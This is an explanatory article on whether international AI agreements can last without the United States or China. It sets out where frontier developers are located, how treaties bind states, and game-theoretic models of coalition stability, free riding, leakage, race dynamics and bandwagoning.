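# Can international AI agreements last when a major AI country stays outside?

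## What does it mean for a major AI country to stay outside an agreement?

An international AI agreement is an arrangement in which states set common rules or work together on building, selling and using AI systems. Such agreements range from a treaty that would forbid its members to train certain models to an organisation that lends money and runs courses for officials. Membership is a problem for agreements on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because few countries host the companies that build it. These countries are called major developer states. A holdout is a state that could join an agreement and matters to its success but stays out. For frontier AI, the holdout that matters is the United States, China, or both.

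A major AI country's absence from an agreement raises two questions. The first is whether a regime (the rules, institutions and expectations by which states jointly govern a subject) can hold when it covers only some of the states that matter. The second is whether the absent country's allies will join against its wishes. The answers can differ. An agreement could fail even if every ally joined, because the leading AI companies are in the absent country. It could also work without most of those allies if the members' markets were large enough for them to enforce the rules.

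### Where the frontier developers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, found that developers in the United States built every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index since 2023. The index combines results on many tests into one score. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those data end in December 2025. A year later, ChinaTalk's newsletter analysis *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still put China six to seven months behind, though it relied on Epoch's data for the figure. It would add about two months to the gap because American companies often keep their best models in house for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

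The gap between American and Chinese models may be widening. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 points on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of the difference came from tests newly added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse. According to the article, the lag could reach nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through Asian data centres, and American laboratories had become better at blocking distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

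The safest estimate seems to be that Chinese models lag American ones by half a year or somewhat more. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model just 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026, but a small difference in score can take months to close. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* found that various evaluations over the past year consistently placed Chinese models behind.

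According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States and China are far ahead of all other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count comes from a hand-picked list that can include models for their citations or historical interest, so having a model on it does not mean a country is at the frontier. Britain's position is less clear than its single entry suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Epoch's December 2025 table listed the company's Gemini models under both the United Kingdom and the United States.

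Hardware is even more unevenly distributed. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI chip cluster performance and China held 15%. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips. A place without any frontier developer can therefore matter a good deal to an agreement as a supplier.

Open-weight models blur this geography. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run them, and several of the strongest come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January, or eight points on its index. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in that table, against 159.4 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro. (The seven-month average for Chinese models covers 2023 to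 2025, so the two figures do not conflict.)

The lag is a little longer in cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, which require attacks with many steps, it matched a model nearly seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI also warned against projecting the trend forward, because two closed models had improved unusually sharply in April 2026 and nobody knew whether open models would do the same. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version,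 GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 also turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each.

No government can recall a model once its weights are published. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private systems that no one can monitor. So if a country outside an agreement lets its companies publish weights, it makes the models' capabilities available to every other country, including the agreement's members.

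Neither of the two leading countries has seen much reason to accept strict rules. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can choose to regulate at home. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Because the United States objects to the constraint itself and China objects to verification, a text drafted to satisfy Washington might do nothing to satisfy Beijing.

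### Signing, ratifying and leaving

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which signals that it intends to join, and international law then obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose until it either ratifies or decides not to join. Ratification, for which many constitutions require a vote in parliament, binds the state once the treaty is in force. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. The treaty's text sets how many states must ratify before it enters into force, and sometimes requires particular kinds of state to be among them. Many treaties let a member withdraw after a period of notice.

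The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies the rule that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A country that stays outside a treaty therefore breaks no law when it does what the members have agreed not to do. Much of AI diplomacy produces declarations, principles and codes instead of treaties, and these do not legally bind even the states that endorse them.

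### Three kinds of arrangement

How much harm a major AI country's absence does depends on what the agreement is for. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* sorts the bodies that scholars and officials have proposed into seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus and norms, policy coordination, enforcement of restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. It deals separately with domestic regulation that affects other countries. Three broader categories are enough to examine the problem of holdouts: agreements to limit development, market-access rules, and cooperation bodies.

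An agreement to limit development commits its members to stop or restrict building certain AI systems. A holdout can do the most damage under this kind of agreement, because it can build the dangerous system anyway and the members' restraint gives it time to do so. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as arguing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

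That reasoning assumes that the follower's speed is fixed, which ChinaTalk disputes. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the think tank IFP that, on past trends, this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, to roughly the gap that Epoch observes. If the American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new advances to copy and would slow down too. Nobody can say with confidence by how much, because the evidence on distillation is thin.

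The argument applies if China stays outside, but not if the United States does. An agreement that includes the United States but not China still covers the most advanced models and can hold the frontier back for as long as the American lead lasts. If the United States stays outside, the agreement restrains only companies that were already behind, while the frontier keeps advancing. The agreement could then at best limit how many countries follow.

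Market-access rules apply to any company that sells in a territory, wherever it is based. The leading example is the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems. Such rules don't need the consent of the company's home government, and a country outside the agreement cannot defeat them merely by building AI systems. It can try to shelter its companies by threatening the regulating territory with retaliation or by encouraging the companies to resist. According to Chatham House, fear of an American backlash is already one reason for the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness. Chatham House also reports that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, while few governments have copied the AI Act. Members can still use access to their customers as leverage, but this is less effective for models that people can download for free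 from abroad.

Cooperation bodies offer training, funds, standards or discussion and demand little restraint. A major AI country that stays outside deprives such a body of money and standing, and perhaps of expertise, since companies on its territory hold most of the knowledge about frontier models, but it cannot easily stop the others from meeting. According to Chatham House, many developing countries care more about access to computing power, data and infrastructure than about writing their own rules. A body that supplies those things still has something to offer them when a major AI country is absent, provided that someone funds it.

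One organisation can belong to more than one of these kinds. For example, a cooperation body may draft technical standards that governments later write into their market rules. A holdout's companies then have to meet standards that their own government did not help draft.

### What counts as lasting

An agreement is durable if its members stay in it and comply with it, and if it continues to achieve its purpose. A treaty can remain in force long after it has stopped changing what anyone does, so remaining in force is not enough to make it durable.

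An agreement can fail to achieve its purpose even if every member stays and complies. Suppose twenty states agree not to train models above a certain size, and none leaves or cheats. A company in a non-member state then trains such a model and publishes the weights, and within weeks people in all twenty states are running it. This is an extreme case of leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply.

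The tests also differ in how hard they are to apply. Counting members is easy, but checking compliance with limits on development takes inspections or good intelligence, and judging an agreement's effect means guessing what would have happened without it. A cooperation body passes the compliance test almost automatically because it requires so little of its members, so its perfect record is no evidence that a treaty with real limits would do as well.

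### The institutions that exist

No single organisation governs AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a "regime complex", meaning overlapping arrangements with different members and purposes and no authority at the top. This suits a subject with many parts, but it also lets a dissatisfied state found a rival body instead of joining an existing one. Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that there are many frameworks, made up mostly of non-binding commitments, and that only a few states take part continuously in the important ones.

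| Institution | Purpose | Legal force | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies (2019) | Common principles for trustworthy AI | Non-binding | China |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Ethical standards | Non-binding | United States (as of March 2024) |
| G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | Principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Voluntary | China |
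| AI summits, from Bletchley Park (2023) onwards | Shared statements on risks and benefits | Political declarations | United States and United Kingdom, from the Paris statement of 2025 |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2025) | Scientific assessment; discussion among governments | Non-binding | Open to all UN members |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds states that ratify | China; the United States has only signed |
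| EU AI Act (2024) | Rules for AI systems sold in the EU | Binding on companies | All non-EU states, though their companies must comply to sell there |
| Pax Silica (2025) | AI, chip and mineral supply chains, under American leadership | Non-binding | China |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, WAICO (2026) | Cooperation on AI, on a Chinese proposal | Formal organisation | United States |

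Of the nine agreements, only the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act contain legally binding rules on AI, and neither the United States nor China is a full party to either. None of the nine requires its members to stop or slow the development of frontier models.

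## When can an agreement among some states hold without the others?

When a state holds back from a dangerous activity, the benefit often reaches every country, including those that don't hold back. A state free rides when it enjoys that benefit but leaves the restraint to others. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, compares such problems to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Two companies in that position could sign a contract and have a court enforce it, but states have no such court. They can refuse to join a treaty or withdraw later, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must find it in their own interest to join, stay and comply.

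Economists developed the theory of self-enforcing agreements mainly for pollution. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can achieve little more than no cooperation would. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace the theory's test of stability to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). In the early models, stable coalitions typically had two or three members.

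### An example with ten states

Suppose ten identical states each decide whether to hold back from some risky kind of AI development. Each state that holds back makes all ten safer, which every state values at 1, but gives up something it values at 2.5. The numbers are illustrative, but the set-up follows a simple version of the theory that Karp and Zhao describe in *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol* (2006). States first decide whether to join the agreement. The members then do whatever gives them the highest joint payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

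If k members hold back, each member gets k − 2.5 and each outsider gets k. No state would hold back alone, because it would lose 2.5 and gain 1. Two members would each get −0.5, so they would not hold back either. Three members would each get 0.5, so holding back is worthwhile for them, and the seven outsiders would each get 3.

This coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would no longer find it worth holding back and everyone would get 0, so the leaver would lose its 0.5. If a fourth state joined, it would get 1.5 instead of the 3 it gets outside. Larger coalitions are unstable because any member could gain by leaving while the rest still held back. If all ten states joined, each would get 7.5, far more than any state gets under the stable agreement, but any one of them could get 9 by leaving. The stable coalition yields 22.5 in total, which is 30% of the 75 that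 full membership would yield.

Nothing in the example determines which three states join, and every state would rather be among the seven that don't.

States can also choose how much to restrain themselves. Barrett (1995) calculated a case in which ten countries choose how much pollution to cut, in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO (the UN's food and agriculture agency). Three members again form the stable coalition. Each cuts three times as much as an outsider and gets 4,600, while each outsider gets 6,200. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The agreement raises the ten countries' total from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. The agreement therefore achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

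### Why large coalitions tend to gain little

In the ten-state example, the size of the stable coalition depends on the cost of restraint, though not in the direction one might expect.

| Cost of holding back | Members of the stable coalition | Total gain of all ten states | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 7.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
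| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The coalition grows as the cost of restraint rises. At a cost of 9.5, no state comes out ahead unless all ten hold back, so each member knows that leaving would end the agreement. At a cost of 1.5, two states gain from holding back even if the other eight do not, so the eight can leave it to them. But full cooperation is worth only 5 in total when the cost is 9.5, compared with 85 when it is 1.5. Karp and Zhao conclude that, in this model, agreements are effective only when they are unimportant.

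Barrett found much the same in a richer model. According to his FAO report, when many countries are involved, most will join an agreement only if full cooperation would achieve barely more than no cooperation. When one country leaves a large group, the others lose little, so they would relax their own efforts only slightly in response, and that punishment is too mild to keep anyone in.

This finding rests on strong assumptions. *Modesty may pay* (2008) lists some of the usual ones: there is only one agreement, states outside it act alone, and all states decide at the same time. Most versions also assume that states are identical. If the coalition instead moves first and outsiders respond, even a coalition of all countries can be stable. However, according to *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022), such large coalitions would have to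 cut pollution so far that emissions became negative. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, use another cost function and find no regular relation between the potential gains from cooperation and the number of states that cooperate. They therefore reject the general claim that cooperation is lowest where it is most valuable. The agreements in Barrett's own results ranged from no members to all countries, depending on the functions he chose. He was more confident that an agreement could achieve little when many countries were involved.

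Differences among real states might help an agreement hold. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to space debris, cites earlier work in which differences in costs and benefits allow larger and more useful coalitions. But Grabisch and colleagues cite a result in which large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that contribute little to the common goal. The second result looks more relevant to AI because most states host no frontier developer. These states would give up almost nothing by promising not to train a frontier model, so a treaty could gather a hundred of them without reducing the risk by much.

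Stability also depends on the order of decisions. In the ten-state example, members decide whether to hold back after they know how many have joined, so one departure can end everyone's restraint. If the treaty instead sets members' obligations before states join, and the remaining members keep to them when one leaves, the leaver saves 2.5 and loses only 1. Karp and Zhao show that stable membership then falls to zero. A treaty that capped the size of AI training runs regardless of membership would have this weakness, unless it took effect only once enough states had ratified it.

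This is a problem for any coalition that hopes to last without a major country. The more firmly the members commit to carrying on, the more certain the absent state can be that it will benefit from their restraint without restraining itself. If a single departure would instead end the whole agreement, a member of the ten-state coalition would lose 7.5 by leaving, and full membership would be stable. Grabisch and colleagues describe models that assume the remaining members carry on after a departure, models that assume the agreement collapses, and models in which farsighted states try to predict who else would leave if they did.

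Free riding is a problem only when outsiders share in an agreement's benefits, so it mainly threatens agreements to limit AI development. Market-access rules chiefly protect people in the territory that adopts them, so that territory gains even if no other state follows. A cooperation body can reserve its courses, funds and computing power for members. Agreements on market access or cooperation can therefore hold among a few states without the others' help.

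### When safety depends on the least careful state

In the ten-state example, each state's restraint adds the same amount to total safety. But sometimes one careless actor can undo everyone else's precautions, which economists call a weakest-link problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that most policy goals for AI will require some assurance that all relevant actors worldwide uphold the same norms.

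If ten AI projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If nine of them stop, the chance falls to 5%, so an agreement that leaves out one project still removes most of the danger.

Now suppose that the project outside the agreement carries a 30% chance of catastrophe and the other nine still carry 5% each. The total risk starts at 1 − 0.7 × 0.95⁹, or about 56%. If the nine stop, it falls only to 30%. Stopping the reckless project alone would cut it to 37%, about as much as stopping seven of the others. The number of members is then a poor guide to how safe the world is. It is also unclear which country's projects would be the reckless ones, because the leader builds the most capable systems but a follower in a hurry may take less care.

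The assumption of independence is doubtful. Developers use similar methods and copy from one another, so the same hidden flaw could affect them all. In the extreme case, ten projects that each carry a 5% risk would all fail in the same circumstances. The total risk would then be 5% instead of 40%, and it would still be 5% after nine projects stopped. To the extent that failures have common causes, a partial agreement reduces the total risk by less than in the first calculation.

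Projects also affect how careful their rivals are. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race creates pressure to build powerful systems before anyone can adequately control them. If nine competitors stopped, the tenth might feel able to slow down, and its 30% risk could fall. It might instead hire the others' researchers, win their customers, and move faster. Stopping the nine would still lower the overall risk unless the tenth's risk rose to 56% or more.

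States' incentives also change when safety depends on the weakest link. In the ten-state example, restraint might instead be worth 10 to each state if all ten hold back, and nothing if even one refuses. Each state still gives up 2.5 by holding back. If everyone holds back, each state gets 7.5, and a state that leaves gets 0. Nobody can free ride, because one state's refusal destroys the benefit for all, including itself. But a state that expects any other to refuse would give up 2.5 for nothing, so it refuses as well, and universal refusal is also stable. Agreement then depends on whether states trust one another to hold back. A single state that would have to give up more than 10 can also defeat an agreement that the other nine want. Few real dangers are this extreme, but a holdout comes closer to having a veto as a danger approaches this case.

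### Leakage

A free rider carries on as before while others restrain themselves. Leakage is worse because outsiders do more of the restricted activity as members do less. Barrett gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members worried that production would move to countries outside the treaty.

Leakage raises the number of states an agreement needs. Suppose that outsiders in the original ten-state example expand enough to cancel a fifth of the members' restraint. Three members would then get 3 × 0.8 − 2.5 = −0.1 each, so the agreement would need a fourth. If outsiders cancelled three-fifths, the agreement would need seven members. The calculation leaves out the outsiders' earnings from the business they pick up, which give them another reason to stay outside.

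It is uncertain how much AI development would move to countries outside the agreement. Researchers can emigrate and companies can train models abroad, but a large training run needs many advanced chips. A country that obtained the chips could put them to use quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of one using a gigawatt of power would take 12 months.

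The direction of the effect may depend on which country stays outside. If China did, leakage might be small because Chinese developers would have fewer American advances to copy. If the United States did, companies and researchers elsewhere could move their work there, where most of the chips already are.

Market-access rules are less exposed to leakage, because a company cannot escape them by moving its development abroad. Leakage can also help hold an agreement together. Barrett points out that members losing business to outsiders have their own reasons to restrict trade with them, which makes a threat to do so more believable.

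### The fear of losing a race

A free rider is happy for other states to hold back, while a state in a race worries that they won't, or that they will only pretend to. Katzke and Futerman examine the case for racing to build artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at almost every cognitive task. The case assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first.

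Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centres before the rival's AI system was ready. If the developers lost control of a system able to defeat a superpower's army, it would threaten their own country too. Even if they kept control, the system would give a few people enormous power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race and races only if it expects the others to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever it expected the others to do.

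If they are right, an agreement among all the racers is easier to reach than free-riding theory suggests, because reliable inspections could supply much of the missing trust. But an agreement that leaves out one of the racers is harder to keep, because members who believe the outsider is racing have a reason to resume racing themselves. Finke thinks a realistic chance that a non-member will overtake the members is a likely ground for withdrawing from a treaty that limits AI.

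The argument is weaker if AI improves gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept that a decisive advantage would require a very rapid leap in military capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrents. Without such a leap, rivals could keep up and would lose less by coming second. The argument also fails for a government that expects to win the race safely, because it may not prefer mutual restraint.

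### When would the leader sign?

Aarne and Petrie put numbers on this choice. Their report is about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed type of security processor that would let other countries verify what an AI chip had done or limit what it could do. An appendix models two powers or blocs that have agreed to restrict AI development. It uses four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to each side of keeping to the agreement, which they set at 1.
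- U(W) is the value of winning an AI race without a catastrophe, measured on the same scale.
- P(doom) is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the chance that a side wins the race if it is the first to break the agreement.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable value for U(W) and 10% for P(doom). They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. With these values, the agreement is stable if a cheating state's chance of winning is below 74%. They think hardware checks could probably expose cheating quickly enough to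 keep the chance below that level.

The leader makes the same calculation when deciding whether to join, except that it starts ahead. The table below applies the formula to leaders with different chances of winning outside the treaty. U(W) is 1.5 throughout, and the middle column assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe.

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of staying out (joining is worth 1) | Chance of catastrophe above which it joins |
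|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.81 | Joins at any level |
| 70% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 80% | 1.08 | 17% |
| 90% | 1.22 | 26% |
| 100% | 1.35 | 33% |

Aarne and Petrie write that a leader with an 80% chance of winning may still want to join, given plausible values. With their own example values it would narrowly prefer to stay out, since 1.08 is more than 1. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above 17%, or if it valued victory at less than about 1.39. If the chance of catastrophe were above a third, even a leader that was certain to win any race that ended safely would join. (The appendix gives this last threshold as 1/U(W), or 67%, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W), or 33%.)

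The follower can change the leader's decision by offering concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader. A leader with an 80% chance of winning needs terms worth slightly more than 1.08. The follower can offer them and still be better off, because its own 20% chance of winning is worth only 0.27 outside the treaty. If the leader valued victory at 2 instead of 1.5, the follower would have to make a much larger concession, because the terms would have to be worth more than 1.44.

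Terms that persuade a leading state to sign may not keep the agreement going. Barrett argues that states find it easier to divide the gains from cooperation than to enforce cooperation, and that payments alone barely change what they can enforce. A leading state that slowed down in return for concessions might lose the lead that had secured them, and the follower could then withdraw them.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model is crude. It assigns 0 both to losing to a rival and to the destruction of humanity, though a government would presumably prefer to lose. If losing were worth 0.5, the value of staying out would rise from 1.08 to 1.17 for a leader with an 80% chance of winning. The model also treats the chance of catastrophe as fixed, although a state that is far ahead could use some of its lead to proceed more carefully. This matters for the United States, whose government may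 believe its lead lets it reduce the danger by itself. Because the model has only two players, it can show whether the leader would sign, but not whether the remaining states would keep an agreement without it.

### What the models leave out

The ten-state example and the race model each describe a single decision, but real governments meet repeatedly. According to a standard result in game theory, patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain almost any form of cooperation by threatening to retaliate. Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate. Punishing a breach usually hurts those who impose the punishment, so they are tempted to make a new deal instead, and everyone knows this in advance. With three or more states, full cooperation may then be impossible. A repeated game with renegotiation in his 1994 paper had already given the same pessimistic result as his other model.

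Karp and Sakamoto are more hopeful. In their model, no state can commit itself for more than one period, and negotiations reopen whenever a state abandons the current agreement. Members of a small, ineffective agreement abandon it at the first opportunity, because next time they might be the free riders. Members of a large agreement stay, because leaving would risk years of failed agreements. This works only if states believe that another success is possible but far from certain, a belief they call sober optimism. A large agreement can therefore follow a series of failures.

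AI probably leaves too little time for such a series. Repeated play also stops working if the first state to build a sufficiently powerful system gains a permanent advantage, because the others could not retaliate in a later round. Repeated play seems better suited to market rules and technical standards, which governments can revise many times.

Treaties have a better record than the simplest models predict. Karp and Sakamoto cite a count of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements between 1800 and 2018, including amendments and protocols, and note that members usually comply even when a treaty contains no sanctions. But high compliance may only mean that states sign treaties requiring what they would have done anyway. Barrett adds that free riding can persist even when every country has joined a treaty, because the members may have secured full participation by requiring very little.

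Reputation could make deeper agreements stable. Grabisch and colleagues add a penalty for leaving to their model and find that it can produce larger stable coalitions. They justify the penalty by the harm a departure does to the remaining members, but a loss of reputation would have the same effect. In the ten-state example, a penalty of 1.5 would be enough to keep all ten states in. Finke expects reputation to be great powers' main reason to comply with an AI limit if nobody can enforce it through the chips. However, a penalty for leaving does not bring in a state that never joined.

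Finally, the models treat each state as a single decision-maker. In reality, a few companies would bear much of the cost of an AI limit, while the benefit would be spread across the population and hard to see. A government might therefore reject a treaty that would benefit its country, or sign one that its legislature then refuses to ratify. Domestic politics can also help a treaty. Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain, where polls exist, but he warns that a fixed expiry date would give affected companies a chance to lobby against renewal.

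## Why do states join what other states have joined?

In the ten-state example, an outsider is 1.5 better off staying out than joining, whether three states have joined or nine. Yet governments often join agreements and groups because other governments have. Political scientists call this bandwagoning, a term for two different processes. A state may side with a stronger power because it fears that power or hopes to share in its gains. Or it may join a group that has become more useful, or worse to be left out of, as its membership has grown. An absent superpower can keep its allies out of an agreement if they follow power, but enough other members can bring them in if they respond to the size of the membership.

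### Siding with the stronger power

Walt, in *The origins of alliances* (1987), studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states joined forces against a threatening power more often than they sided with it. How threatening a state looks depends on its strength, but also on its proximity, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. Walt saw siding with the threatening power, or bandwagoning, as a form of giving in, in which a vulnerable state makes concessions to that power in the hope that it will attack someone else. He expected this mainly from weak states and those with no other available ally.

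Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that Walt had looked only at states facing a serious threat and so could not have found states that joined the stronger side for gain. In 1670, for example, Charles II of England agreed to join Louis XIV's planned attack on the Dutch in return for £225,000 a year and some territory. Schweller thinks rewards attract followers better than threats do, because a state that joins under duress deserts at the first chance. He also expects states to follow powers whose aims they share, with dissatisfied states drawn to a rising power that wants to change the existing order and satisfied states to the coalition that defends it.

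Schweller illustrates his claim with cases from the Italian Wars to the Second World War, but he does not count how often states bandwagoned for gain and how often they refused. Walt tested whether economic and military aid determined alignments and found that aid alone had little effect. That is a reason to doubt that a cooperation body can win states' loyalty by offering training and computing power, though the offer may well persuade them to join. Both men were also writing about military alliances, where siding with one power usually means opposing another, whereas a state can belong to two AI organisations at once.

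### Joining because of the numbers

A growing group can attract more states regardless of who leads it. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, describe this effect in technology markets, where a product is often more useful when more people use compatible ones. The first users to switch to a new standard suffer most from incompatibility, so a market may keep an old standard for too long. But people who still use the old standard are worse off once others abandon it, so a market can also switch too readily.

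The ten-state example works this way if we also assume that each member of the agreement makes every outsider 0.3 worse off, perhaps by restricting trade with it or shutting it out of joint research. With k members, an outsider now gets k − 0.3k, or 0.7k. If it joins, it gets (k + 1) − 2.5, or k − 1.5. An outsider therefore does better by joining when 0.3k is more than 1.5, that is, when k is more than 5.

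| Members already | Outsider's payoff if it stays out | Outsider's payoff if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

An agreement among three states stays at three, and if a fourth or fifth joined, members would gain by leaving. An agreement that starts with six grows until all ten states have joined. Nobody then wants to leave, because leaving would reduce a state's payoff from 7.5 to 6.3. If three outsiders joined the three-state agreement together, it would reach six members and continue to grow, and each of the three would see its payoff rise from 2.1 to 3.5. A bloc that decides as one, as the European Union sometimes does, could bring them in as a single step.

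The small agreement stops growing only if each state considers just the present membership. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) found that firms with identical preferences and complete information would not remain trapped in an inferior standard, but that firms with incomplete information might. Likewise, if the seven outsiders among the ten states chose in turn and irreversibly, and each knew the others' payoffs, the fourth state would join because it could work out that the other six would follow. A government that doesn't know whether others see the danger as it does cannot count on them to follow.

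The tipping point is the net cost of joining divided by the loss that each member causes an outsider, here 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5. If the loss per member were 0.2, the agreement would need eight members before it grew by itself. If it were 0.1, the tipping point would be 15, which is impossible to reach because there are only ten states.

Existing membership affects outsiders differently in the three kinds of AI arrangement. A shared technical standard for selling AI systems hurts outsiders without anyone intending it, because their products don't fit the standard. An agreement to limit development hurts outsiders only if its members set out to penalise them. A cooperation body requires so little of its members that it hardly needs a tipping point to attract them. If its members share a fixed fund, a large membership may even put states off, because each would get less.

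A large state can have reason to stay out however many others join. Nine members can take at most 2.7 from an outsider, and a state's own restraint is worth 1 to it, so a state that gives up more than 3.7 by holding back never joins. A major developer state may well give up more than that, because it has more to lose and its large home market makes exclusion elsewhere less painful. However, its restraint would also add more to every state's safety, including its own. If that restraint were worth 3 to each state instead of 1, it would join as long as it gave up less than 5.7.

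The large state's absence also makes it harder to bring in the rest. Suppose the members lose so much leverage without its market that each can impose a loss of only 0.2 on an outsider. The agreement would then need eight members instead of six before it began to grow.

### Joining an arrangement one would rather not have

In the example, all ten states gain from full membership, but states can join an arrangement that leaves them worse off. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in 2000 that powerful states can set up an arrangement without waiting for weaker ones, thereby removing the status quo the weaker ones preferred. He called this go-it-alone power. The weaker states then join because exclusion would be worse, even though they would rather the arrangement had never existed.

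Suppose one of the ten states sees no danger in AI and places no value on anyone's restraint. It still loses 2.5 by holding back. Once the other nine have joined, it would lose 2.7 by staying out, so it joins. This leaves it 2.5 worse off than before the agreement existed. If a single other member left, it would lose only 2.4 by staying out, so it would leave too. An agreement with many members may therefore include several that would prefer it to collapse.

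A coalition has go-it-alone power only if its plan works without the states outside it. The European Union's market rules meet this condition, but a promise not to build frontier models would not if only countries without frontier developers made it. A major developer state has more of this power, since it could offer its AI systems and chips only to countries that join its own group.

### Clubs of friends

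In the explanations so far, a state cares how many others have joined but not which ones. In *Who Joins the Club?* (2025), Davis summarises the argument of her book *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) that international organisations work much like social clubs. Membership depends less on technical qualifications than on strategic alignment with powerful states, and flexible entry rules let members favour their friends. Alignment affects both which states apply and which ones get in.

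*The forces of attraction* (Davis and Pratt, 2020) gives two reasons why states join what other states have joined. Economic cooperation makes a country richer and therefore stronger, which governments want for their allies but not for their rivals. Governments can also use membership as a bargaining chip. Turkey became a founding member of the OECD in 1961 although it could contribute little to economic coordination. The United States has used its veto over Iran's entry into the World Trade Organization in negotiations about nuclear weapons.

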